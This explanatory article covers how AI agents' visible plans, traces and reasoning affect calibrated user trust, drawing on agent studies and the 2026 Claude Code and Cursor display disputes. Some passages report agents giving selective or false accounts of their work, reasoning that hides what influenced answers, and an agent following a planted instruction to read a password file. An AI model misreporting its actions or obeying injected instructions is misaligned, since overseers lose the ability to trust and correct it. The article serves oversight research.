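# Building user trust in AI agents by making their actions visible

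## Trust, reliance and what a user can see of an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or running a command, to complete a task for a person. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of agents as everyday assistants, describes such an agent as an entity that perceives its context, makes decisions and takes actions in response. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until somebody uses it, an agent's wrong action may already have happened by the time the user reads about it.

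Agents often work faster, and for longer, than a person can follow. Products therefore show users parts of the work, such as a plan beforehand or a summary at the end. Their designers hope that users who can see what an agent does will trust it as much as it deserves. Much of the vocabulary for studying whether users trust agents appropriately comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where operators had to decide how much to rely on machines they could not fully inspect.

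### One task, step by step

A user might ask an agent to tidy an inbox and cancel an unused subscription. The agent works through a series of tool calls, each a single action with one tool. It might first search the mailbox for newsletters, group them by sender and archive 400 old ones. It then searches for receipts and finds two monthly charges, one for a video service and one for photo storage. It looks for signs of recent use and finds none for the video service since spring, so it opens that company's account page in a browser and presses the "cancel" button. Finally, it tells the user that the inbox is tidy and that it has cancelled the subscription.

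The model uses the result of each tool call to choose the next one. Anthropic's 2026 guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that an early mistake can therefore spread. If the agent misreads the receipts, it can carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong account.

Short requests also break up into several steps. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), a study of an in-car assistant, gives the example of a driver who wants to go to an acquaintance's address, which is somewhere in an email, and to stop at a fast charger if the battery runs low. The assistant searches the contacts, searches for a charger and starts the navigation. This takes about 45 seconds, during which the driver gets no feedback unless the assistant displays something.

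### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Later studies of agents still cite this definition. Both conditions hold in the inbox example, because the user doesn't know in advance which messages the agent will move and could lose one that matters or pay for another year of a subscription.

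Reliance is what the user does: delegating a task, approving an action, or accepting a result without checking it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect it. A user who trusts the agent completely may still cancel a subscription by hand because explaining the task would take longer than doing it, while a user with doubts may approve the agent's cancellation because they are in a hurry. Checking may also be a habit with little connection to trust, a possibility that *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises about everyday chatbot use. Researchers interested in both trust and reliance therefore have to measure both, usually with a questionnaire for trust and a record of behaviour for reliance.

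An agent's trustworthiness is how well it does its job. A user's trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability, which can vary from task to task. Suppose the agent sorts newsletters correctly 99 times in 100 but picks the right subscription to cancel only seven times in ten. A user who thinks the agent is "pretty good" overall trusts it too little with the newsletters and too much with the subscription. That user's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting particular functions rather than the whole system. They also call for temporal specificity, meaning trust that follows changes in capability over time. If the video company redesigns its account page next month, for example, an agent that used to cancel reliably might begin to fail.

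People can rely on automation too much, or they can neglect or underuse it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these problems misuse and disuse, terms the field still uses. They wrote that misuse can lead people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions, and that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots failed to take over while an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when a faulty navigation system let the ship drift until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

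Overreliance on an agent means accepting work that is wrong, as when a user reads that the agent has cancelled a subscription, closes the window and goes on paying for it. Underreliance means refusing or redoing work that is right. If a user re-sorts 400 newsletters that the agent had filed correctly, the agent has saved no time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses much the same definitions for AI predictions and notes that underreliance gets less study although it can do as much harm. He et al. also count it as underreliance when a user sets aside an agent that makes some mistakes but fewer than the user would. For example, a user who misfiles one message in twenty has no good reason to take newsletter sorting back from an agent that misfiles one in a hundred.

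### Where trust comes from

Two people can watch the same agent do the same work and trust it to different degrees. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes Hoff and Bashir's model, which divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, it varies with age, culture and personality, among other things. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the person's current confidence in their own ability. Learned trust comes from what the person learns about the system before and during use.

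The situational layer of trust can mislead people badly. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer described having to trust the model about code libraries they had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they could not have recognised many of the problems it might contain. These developers relied on the agent most where they were least able to judge its work. Lee and See report a similar pattern from older experiments, in which operators with low self-confidence were more inclined to hand control to the automation.

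A display of the agent's work mainly affects learned trust, which develops through use. But Lee and See observe that people may monitor automation less often once they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults they never notice. People who distrust a system stop using it, so they have little chance to find out that it has improved. In the inbox, a user who stopped opening the archive in March doesn't know how well the agent sorted email in April, however much they trust it by then.

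### Five places to look

An agent's work can become visible at five points, and each lets the user answer a different question.

| What the user can look at | In the inbox task | Question the user can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | "Archive old newsletters, then find and cancel the video subscription" | Has the agent understood what I want? |
| A single action, just before it happens | A request to approve pressing "cancel" on the account page | Do I want this particular thing to happen? |
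| The work in progress | A counter showing 260 of 400 newsletters moved | Is it on course, or should I step in? |
| The finished result | The closing message, the sorted inbox, the account page | Did I get what I asked for? |
| The stored log | Every tool call, with its time and target | What exactly happened, and what might I need to reverse? |

Designers call the list of intended steps a plan preview, and a pause for approval a confirmation step or permission prompt. Information from one stage does not settle questions about the next. For example, a plan preview can show that the agent plans to cancel the video service when the user meant the photo storage, but it cannot show whether the cancellation will go through. A confirmation step can stop a bad action if the user can tell from the prompt that it is bad. Progress displays help users who are watching. Once the result arrives, the user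 can fix a mistake only by undoing it, if that is possible.

Some products offer nearly all of this at once. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a web browser, run code and work with files. Its users can edit the plan, must approve irreversible actions, and can watch the browser live beside a description of each step. They also receive a summary at the end and can go back through screenshots of the run. The paper uses "trace" to mean the information such a product gives users about the agent's steps. Anthropic uses the same word for the complete technical record of a run, which may stay on a server while users see only a short selection. Most of the first twelve people who tried Magentic-UI in these studies found the text, plans and screenshots in its user-facing trace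 wordy or repetitive.

### What the agent did, what it says, and what changed

A trace can mix three kinds of information that look alike on the screen, and a user who mistakes one for another can draw wrong conclusions from the trace even when nothing in it is deceptive.

The software around an agent logs each tool call as it happens, and the agent has no part in writing this log. But the same process that does the work also writes the agent's plans, running commentary and final report, a difference that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) stress in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They compared the two kinds of record across 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, and found that the agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of that omission is harmless, since few readers want a list of every file an agent opened, and the figure may differ for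 agents that do other work. Still, someone who reads only the report sees a small part of the work, selected by the agent.

The agent's stated reason for acting is even weaker evidence. In the inbox task, the agent might explain that it chose the video service because there was no sign of use since spring. That is a sensible reason, and the user can check the account to see whether it is true. But even a true reason may not be what led the model to pick that service. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. An explanation may still help a user decide whether the choice was good, even if it is a poor guide to how the agent will choose next time.

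What an agent reports can differ from what it actually changed. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In a pizza order observed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's running account listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

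Even an accurate log would not always protect the user. Suppose the agent presses "cancel", and the video company then emails a link and keeps the subscription running until somebody clicks it. The log correctly records the button press, and the agent had a sound reason for choosing that subscription, but the company still takes its payment on the first of the month. The user could have found out beforehand only by checking the account page or reading the email, which the agent may by then have archived.

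### More trust, or more accurate trust

Displays affect trust whether or not they carry useful information. Lee and See collected evidence that people's trust in websites depends on surface features such as cool colours, a balanced layout and photographs, which have no obvious link to what the system can do. They advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A display of an agent's work falls short of that goal if it raises trust equally in good and bad work, because it makes users more comfortable without helping them tell the two apart.

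Researchers report the results of experiments on this as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two conditions in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Variants include dz, for studies that compare the same people under both conditions, and Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples.

Kirmayr and colleagues tested an in-car assistant with 45 participants. When the assistant presented its planned steps and interim results, it seemed much faster to participants than when it worked in silence (dz = 1.01), and they trusted it somewhat more (dz = 0.38). Such updates help a driver who would otherwise wonder whether the system had crashed. The experiment measured perceived speed, user experience, task load and trust, so it cannot show whether the updates helped anyone notice an error such as a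 wrong address.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well twelve participants found errors with a redesigned trace. Participants found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their overall accuracy changed little (g = 0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right (g = 0.85). These estimates are rough because the sample was small. Still, if the researchers had asked only about confidence, the new design would have looked like a clear success.

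A study by He and colleagues found a related result with 248 participants and six everyday tasks, some involving payments. Taking part in the planning and execution helped users repair poor plans and fix errors, but it did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was correct. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong.

Behavioural measures of trust need the same caution as questionnaires. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites evidence that as reviewers see more code changes written by agents, they approve more of them and comment less on individual lines. This could be calibrated reliance or overreliance, depending on whether the code deserved approval, and researchers cannot tell which from approval counts without separately checking the code.

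## Speed, efficiency and how much of the work is shown

Every agent product shows some of the agent's steps and omits others, and companies differ widely in what they show. Kirmayr and colleagues describe how three products displayed their work in September 2025. The coding tool Cursor worked almost silently and gave details only to users who asked. Manus, a general-purpose agent, narrated each step. Perplexity, a search service, previewed its steps but didn't show interim results. Companies rarely publish their reasons for these decisions, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff had to defend two of the company's choices in public after users of its coding agent, Claude Code, noticed that information had disappeared from their screens.

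### Why products hide steps

Agents now work for much longer than they used to. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that when the product launched, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went astray, and that a year later it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. A list of every tool call suits a 30-second run, but after a few hours the list is longer than anyone will read, and the lines that matter are hard to find. The inbox task has the same problem on a small scale. If the product prints a line for each of the 400 newsletters, the user can easily miss the one about the subscription.

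Limited screen space adds to the difficulty. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window that displays only text, in a single font size. Cherny added that some terminals draw text so slowly that long output stutters. Several developers disputed this, because terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades. They blamed the software Anthropic had chosen to draw the screen.

Showing the work can also slow it down. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes time and computing power to produce. The agent or a second model has to write any running commentary for users. Displaying a file name takes almost no extra time or computing power, because the software around the agent already has it. Within a few weeks, Claude Code stopped displaying file names as well as reasoning text, which took time to prepare.

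Anthropic may also have a commercial reason to withhold its models' full reasoning. A competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's output, a technique called distillation, and access to the stronger model's reasoning makes this easier. Several people who replied to Cherny in a later thread believed this was Anthropic's reason. Cherny's own explanation mentioned only speed and users' lack of interest. Both explanations could be true, but users have no way to check them.

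### "Read 3 files"

When Claude Code works on a program, it spends much of its time reading and searching files. It used to show users the name of each file and the text of each search. Version 2.1.20, which Anthropic released in late January 2026, replaced these by default with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern".

Cherny wrote that Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release and that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. The display was meant to show the most relevant information and let users open the rest when they wanted it, an approach designers call progressive disclosure. He argued that the default view has to become more selective as models make fewer mistakes and their runs get longer.

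Developers answered that the file names were the relevant information. One, a chief technology officer, explained that in a large business's code, files that mention "payment" or "onboarding" may belong to different parts of the company, and an agent that starts in the wrong part will analyse the wrong thing. This happened to the officer at least once a day. Seeing the file names for the first three seconds was enough to confirm that the agent was in the right place, and the officer could then turn to another task. Other developers interrupted the agent when they saw it reading the wrong files and gave it the information it was missing, which one of them said had saved thousands of tokens. Another pressed Escape whenever the agent began to search a whole directory tree for something the developer could have told it.

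The line "Read 3 files" supports none of this, because it is the same whether the agent read the right files or the wrong ones. One developer asked Cherny what anyone was supposed to do with the number, and another suggested that a spinner would be just as useful. Cherny replied that users still needed some understanding of what the model was doing. He wrote that future models might justify hiding more, "but I don't think we're there yet".

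A bare count such as "Read 3 files" can also hide a security problem. An agent might open a password file unrelated to its task, perhaps because it followed an instruction someone planted in a web page. A user who saw the file's name could stop the agent before it sent the passwords anywhere.

The change hit one developer much harder than the rest. The developer, who is chief technology officer of an accessibility company, uses a screen reader, which speaks the text on the screen aloud. The developer wrote in the same discussion that sighted users had lost convenience, but "I lost the ability to trust the tool." The short display left out the file names, and the developer expected the long one to bury them in other output. A listener has to hear every line, including those a sighted user would skip, so detail on demand works best for people who can skim it by eye.

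Anthropic kept the short lines as the default and reworked an existing setting called verbose mode, whose output had included the model's reasoning and the full output of subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task. Anthropic cut this back to little more than the file paths, with the rest available through a keyboard shortcut. But the setting kept its old name, so developers kept saying they didn't want verbose mode, and Cherny had to explain repeatedly that it now did what they were asking for. He eventually agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it.

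File names partly returned on 17 February. According to Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code (2026), the current file or search now appeared beneath the summary line while the agent was working on it. This helps a user who is watching, but one who comes back ten minutes later sees only the counts. A user-made patch called *show file in collapsed read* restores the names to the finished lines. According to its description, the software had already extracted the names but discarded them when a step ended. The GitHub request that the patch responds to had drawn 184 reactions. On 20 March Anthropic reduced the detail again by shortening reads and searches in outside services to a single line, which names the service but not what the agent looked up there.

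A similar dispute arose over Cursor in July 2026, when a new version folded file reads and searches into a line saying "Explored N tools", even for users who had set their display to "Detailed". In the forum thread *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting* (2026), a staff member replied that the change was intentional and that the agent's calls to outside tools stayed visible. The staff member later withdrew the second statement, because the summary hid those calls too, at every setting. If Cursor's own staff were unsure what the setting hid, users were unlikely to know. One user argued that people cannot supervise an agent without seeing what it reads and searches, and reported feeling less in control of the agent and its work after a morning with the new version.

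Neither dispute shows how many errors users missed as a result. The people who complain in such threads are probably the ones who watched the file names most closely, and Anthropic may be right that most users did not. But users who prefer a shorter display do not necessarily rely on the agent more appropriately. A developer who never looked at the file names was unaffected when they disappeared, but had already been accepting the agent's choice of files without checking it.

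### Hidden reasoning

In February 2026 Claude Code also stopped showing summaries of the model's thinking, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while it works out what to do. Cherny explained that most people didn't look at them. Preparing the summaries took time, so Claude Code responded faster without them. He stressed that the change affected only the display, not the thinking itself. Users could turn the summaries back on with a setting.

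Those who did read the text used it in several ways. Some stopped the agent when its thinking headed in the wrong direction. Others read it after a failure to work out what to change before trying again, and one often discovered an instruction they had forgotten to include in the request. One developer had automated the reading with a program that watched for words such as "pragmatic", which in this developer's experience were a sign of a poor shortcut, and interrupted the agent with a correction. In the thread about file names, another developer said the model had written that it needed to look into several things to understand a problem, and then had not looked into them. A user can catch that only by seeing both the intention and the tool calls.

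Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Tangermann writes in *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models* that the complaint also came up at Claude Code workshops in London. Developers there worried more generally about who would be accountable when agents worked with so much autonomy. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, answered that the system was "incredibly secure" and that Anthropic had communicated too little about its controls. Even if both points are true, a secure agent can still misunderstand its task, and developers had used the reasoning text to notice when it did.

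How much they lost depends partly on whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Commenters in the reasoning thread quoted an Anthropic study that casts doubt on this. The researchers gave models hints to the answers and counted how often the models' reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%, so in most cases someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had influenced the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may be different for current ones. One commenter had often seen another kind of mismatch, in which Claude wrote confused, off-track reasoning but then took the correct action.

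These findings matter most to someone who reads the agent's reasoning for reassurance. The text can still expose a misunderstanding, even if it doesn't reflect what happened inside the model. Suppose the agent in the inbox task writes that the user probably wants to keep the photo storage and drop the video service. A user who wanted the opposite can see that the request was unclear and correct it. Worrying reasoning is therefore often worth acting on, but sensible reasoning is much weaker evidence that the agent is working as it should.

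Hiding the text also made users suspicious. In the same weeks, Anthropic began letting the model decide how long to think, and in early March it lowered the default effort from high to medium. By April heavy users were trading theories about why Claude had become worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". The writer of one long complaint, who had analysed stored sessions, accused Anthropic of hiding the reasoning so that nobody would notice there was less of it. Cherny maintained that hiding the text had no effect on the thinking itself, and Anthropic told Axios that it had not changed the default effort because of a shortage of computing power. Users could not tell who was right from what was on their screens.

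### When the agent itself writes less

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that users were right that something had gone wrong, and traced their complaints to three changes, all made to save time or text. One change lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model had sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic decided that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.

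Another change, on 26 March, was meant to make it quicker to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour by deleting the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent continued working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it become forgetful and repetitive.

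On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. In a broader set of tests, performance fell by 3% on one, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

To users, an agent that writes less looks the same as a product that displays less, but the effects can be very different. The agent can work as before if the software only hides some of its text, but its work may suffer if it has to write less, because a language model builds each step on the text that came before it. A designer who wants less text on the screen therefore takes less risk by letting the agent write in full and choosing what to display afterwards, although this saves no tokens. Even a display change can have side effects. Anthropic found that a separate change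 to how Claude Code displayed reasoning had suppressed the memory bug in most command-line sessions, which is partly why its staff failed to catch the bug in testing.

### Waiting and visible effort

A frozen screen makes people wonder whether anything is happening, so the in-car experiment by Kirmayr and colleagues tested regular progress updates. Each participant sat in a car mock-up and read eight requests aloud. Half of the tasks had three steps and took 26 seconds, and the rest had six steps and took 45 seconds. In the silent version, participants heard a click, saw a message that the assistant was planning, and then waited for a full spoken answer, which came after 18 or 33 seconds. In the other version, the assistant announced a planned step or an interim result every five seconds, in speech and on a screen. Both versions took the same total time. During half of the tasks, participants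 also had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

Participants still found the version with updates much faster. On a seven-point scale of speed, they gave 4.97 to the 45-second tasks with updates and 4.10 to the 26-second silent tasks. They also reported a better user experience with updates (dz = 0.54). The researchers had expected the extra messages to increase task load, but it fell slightly (dz = −0.26), mainly because participants felt less frustrated. The small gain in trust is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, so the true gain could be close to zero.

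The experiment could not test whether that trust was calibrated, because the researchers scripted every answer and describe no errors in the scripts. They also told participants that the study was about how feedback was delivered, not how well the AI performed. To test calibration, they would have needed to include trips on which the assistant chose the wrong contact or charger and check whether trust fell on those trips in particular. One result suggests why this matters, since participants rated the version with updates as better at detecting and handling risks (dz = 0.60), even though both versions dealt with the same low battery in the same way.

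A display can change how a wait feels. Kirmayr and colleagues cite work from 1985 showing that progress indicators made computers seem more responsive, and Jakob Nielsen's rule that a waiting user's attention lasts about ten seconds. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) found a stronger effect. When a website showed its work, such as the sources it was searching, people sometimes preferred it to a site that returned identical results instantly. A delay alone does not have this effect. Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that people judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate than its fast ones, but judged a person's slow predictions to be more accurate.

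None of these older studies involved agents, but they point to a risk that progress messages such as "Checking your receipts" and "Comparing charges" could reassure users even if a product played them from a recording. Kirmayr's assistant was in effect a recording, and it still gained some trust. Its updates were potentially useful because they were specific. A driver who hears that the assistant has found Lukas Bergheim can object if they meant a different Bergheim, but "Working on it" gives them nothing to correct. The experiment did not include a version with such empty messages, so it cannot separate the benefit of the content from the benefit of breaking the silence.

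In interviews afterwards, participants wanted plenty of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back when a request was new, ambiguous or important. The assistant could pick a McDonald's by itself, for example, but with emails "a lot can go wrong". Many also asked for a way to mute it, and they disagreed about whether it should keep talking over music. Participants expressed these preferences after a session of about an hour, and none had used an assistant that became quieter over several months. The researchers limit their advice to tasks of up to about a minute, because frequent updates during a half-hour run would probably overwhelm people.

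### Choosing how much to show

Designers have four broad options, which would look like this in the inbox task.

| Design | What the user sees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Silence until the end | "Your inbox is tidy and I have cancelled the subscription" | The user finds out about a wrong turn when it is too late to prevent it |
| Summary with detail on demand | "Moved 400 emails, changed 1 account", with a button to expand each item | The user sees no reason to press the button |
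| Full stream | Every search, email and web page as the agent handles it | The important line goes past among hundreds of others |
| Detail that varies with the stakes | A count for the newsletters, but the company, price and last use for the subscription | The software misjudges which steps matter |

An agent can reasonably work in silence when a task takes a few seconds and the user can easily reverse it. If a voice assistant stays silent for longer, users may conclude that it has failed. Silence matters less to someone who leaves the agent running to do something else, but that person also gives up the chance to redirect it.

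If an agent's interface shows a summary and keeps the details folded, the summary must be specific enough to reveal mistakes, because people open the details when something looks odd. "Read 3 files" and "changed 1 account" never look odd, and the second would still be true if the agent had cancelled the photo storage by mistake. Giving the company's name instead of a count barely lengthens the line and lets the user spot the error without opening anything. The details also need to be quick to reach and still there later. Cursor's users complained that they had to expand several layers to reach a single tool call and search long chats for the folded sections.

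A full stream of the agent's actions contains the most evidence, and the user has to find what matters in it. It doesn't make the agent wait for a decision, as a confirmation step does, but people overlook errors in long traces. It can also distract them from other work. Kirmayr and colleagues found that updates helped people steering a simulated car, but they warn that the result may not hold when the updates and the user's task compete for the same kind of attention, such as when someone is writing while an agent prints messages beside the text.

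Varying the detail with the stakes comes closest to what Kirmayr's participants asked for but is the hardest approach to build. Designers can work out in advance which of a car assistant's actions are risky because there are a limited number of them, but an agent with a web browser can do far too many things for that. Ambiguity is even harder to detect than risk, because language models' estimates of how likely they are to be right are unreliable. If the agent has high confidence in its mistaken conclusion that the video service is the unused one, it will treat the cancellation as routine and give the user little detail.

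Designers can avoid part of this problem by choosing which steps to show based on what the steps do, not how sure the agent is. Anything that spends money, deletes something or contacts another person would then appear in full every time. This rule works badly for reading, which counts as harmless because it changes nothing. The chief technology officer's complaint was about a reading step. An agent that reads the wrong files at the start can go on to edit the wrong part of the program.

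Showing less detail as an agent proves reliable is also risky because the agent's record may come from an earlier version. Cherny wrote that the model under a product like Claude Code changes frequently, and Anthropic's changes in March and April 2026 made it worse for some users within weeks. Users who were shown less detail after months of good work would have had the fewest clues that anything had changed. Kirmayr and colleagues recommend bringing the detail back when reliability falters, but somebody has to notice the decline first. A product could instead restore the detail after every update, without waiting to learn whether the agent had improved or declined.

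## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

The disputes over Claude Code and Cursor left open whether users relied on the agents when the agents were right and stopped them when they were wrong. To find out, researchers need to know both what users believed or did and how often the agent succeeded. Many studies of trust record only what users believed.

### Questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with a questionnaire. The most popular questionnaire first appeared in a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), and then in a journal in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust (such as "The system is dependable")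 and five express distrust (such as "I am wary of the system").

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. Scharowski and colleagues tested this approach with 1,485 people, who watched videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that behaved well or badly. The ratings depended strongly on that behavior, with trust in the chatbot averaging 4.57 when it behaved well and 2.00 when it behaved badly. But separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers much better than a single score, and the researchers advise against calculating a total. They concede that the negative wording of the distrust statements may explain some of the separation.

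A combined score can hide important differences between users. Suppose a newcomer to the inbox agent has no basis for an opinion and gives every statement a 2, for a combined score of 3.7. A regular user has seen the agent sort newsletters well and cancel the wrong subscription, and gives every statement a 5, for a score of 4.2. Both scores look lukewarm, although the regular user has good reasons for both trust and distrust.

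Twelve statements also take too long to answer repeatedly during a task. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) cut them to three in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. One is "I can trust the AI assistant", and the others concern the user's confidence in the assistant and the assistant's reliability. Participants read about an assistant that recommends phone plans. Trust averaged 5.22 when its last recommendation had worked out, and 2.66 when it had left the customer with poor reception and a six-month contract. The scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the assistant's next recommendation, but the study did not test whether they would actually follow it. Participants had also just read how well the assistant performed. Real users have to find that out for themselves, so their ratings can match an agent's reliability only as far as they notice its mistakes.

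Some newer scales deal specifically with language models. Shang, Hsieh and Shah developed one for emotional and cognitive trust in conversational agents in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues tested eight statements on 752 British users in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. These scales are mainly about systems that talk, and adapted versions of older scales rest on a similar assumption. In *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026), for example, students rated the statement "Copilot always provides the advice I require to make my decision." That statement doesn't apply to an agent that has already acted, for example by pressing "cancel".

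A question about reliability will miss cases where an agent does the right thing without permission, such as cancelling the right subscription without the approval the user wanted to give. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 people using a general-purpose agent, found no existing questionnaire on which actions people want to approve, so it used seven new questions, though 20 people are too few to validate them as a scale. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) includes a question that suits agents better than most: "How much do you trust AI agents to execute tasks accurately without human oversight?" However, it covers every task at once, and Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, warns that a general rating can obscure differences between capabilities, such as suggesting a route and carrying out a difficult manoeuvre. For the inbox agent, the simplest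 remedy is to ask about newsletters and subscriptions separately.

A trust questionnaire may also measure how clearly users can see what a system is doing, which is a further problem for studies of visibility. The 19-statement questionnaire reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) includes "The system state was always clear to me." A progress display should raise agreement with that statement even if the agent works no better. If researchers include the answer in a trust score, the display will appear to have increased trust when it may only have made the agent's status easier to see.

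### What users do

Researchers can also use an agent's software to log when users delegate a task, approve an action, interrupt a run or check a result, but each of these behaviours has several possible explanations.

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) measures delegation with an interface in which people can either carry out an operation themselves or hand it to the agent. The operations include reading data, which is fairly safe, and deleting it, which is risky. Someone who delegates the reading but does the deleting themselves is distinguishing between risks, which an overall delegation rate would not show. People may also delegate an operation because it is tedious.

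As with code reviews, approval counts are hard to interpret because a high rate is good only if the actions deserved approval. Interruptions are also ambiguous. Some of the developers who interrupted Claude Code did so to supply missing information, and a user who never interrupts may not be watching. Interruptions become informative when researchers can compare those in runs that were going wrong with those in runs that were going well.

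What people check also matters. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. A product that counts every click on "details" as checking would mix the two groups. In the inbox task, opening the company's account page checks the result, but opening the agent's explanation mostly gives the user more of the agent's own description of what it did.

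In the same study, participants who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. A questionnaire therefore poorly predicts whether a particular user will accept a particular piece of work.

### Expected and actual success

To measure calibration directly, researchers can ask users before each task how likely the agent is to succeed, and then check the results. The calibration gap is:

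calibration gap = mean expected success − actual success rate

If a user on average expects a 90% chance of success from an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the gap is +20 percentage points and the user trusts the agent too much. A negative gap means too little trust. Researchers have to measure the success rate from outcomes, such as a subscription's status on the account page. If they rely on the agent's closing messages, they will count false reports of success as successes.

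An average gap can hide large errors that cancel out. The agent described earlier sorts newsletters correctly 99% of the time but picks the right subscription only 70% of the time. A user who expects 85% from both has a gap of −14 points for newsletters and +15 for subscriptions. If the agent does equal numbers of the two tasks, the average gap is half a point, which looks almost perfect. Researchers therefore have to calculate the gap for each kind of task, and again after the agent changes.

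Measuring the gap between the success rate a user expects and the agent's actual rate takes many tasks. If an agent succeeds in seven cancellations out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. A user whose expectations are right on average may also be unable to tell which cancellations will fail. If the true rate is 70%, someone who expects 70% every time has no gap, but they can't catch bad cancellations at a confirmation step if those look the same to them as good ones.

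### Measures designed for advice

Most research on whether people rely on AI in the right cases concerns settings where the AI suggests an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies. Some measured how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answer after seeing its advice, regardless of whether the AI was right.

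Another common method counts how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this mixes influence with coincidence. If a person and an AI both judge a hotel review to be fake, the person may have ignored the AI entirely. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer of their own, show them the AI's answer, and then ask for a final one. They count only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and calculate two ratios:

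relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to listen to the AI would score 1 on each. Low relative AI reliance means underreliance, and low relative self-reliance means overreliance.

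Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. With the highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, which was borderline statistically significant, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same (72% and 69%). Average trust ratings hardly differed (4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

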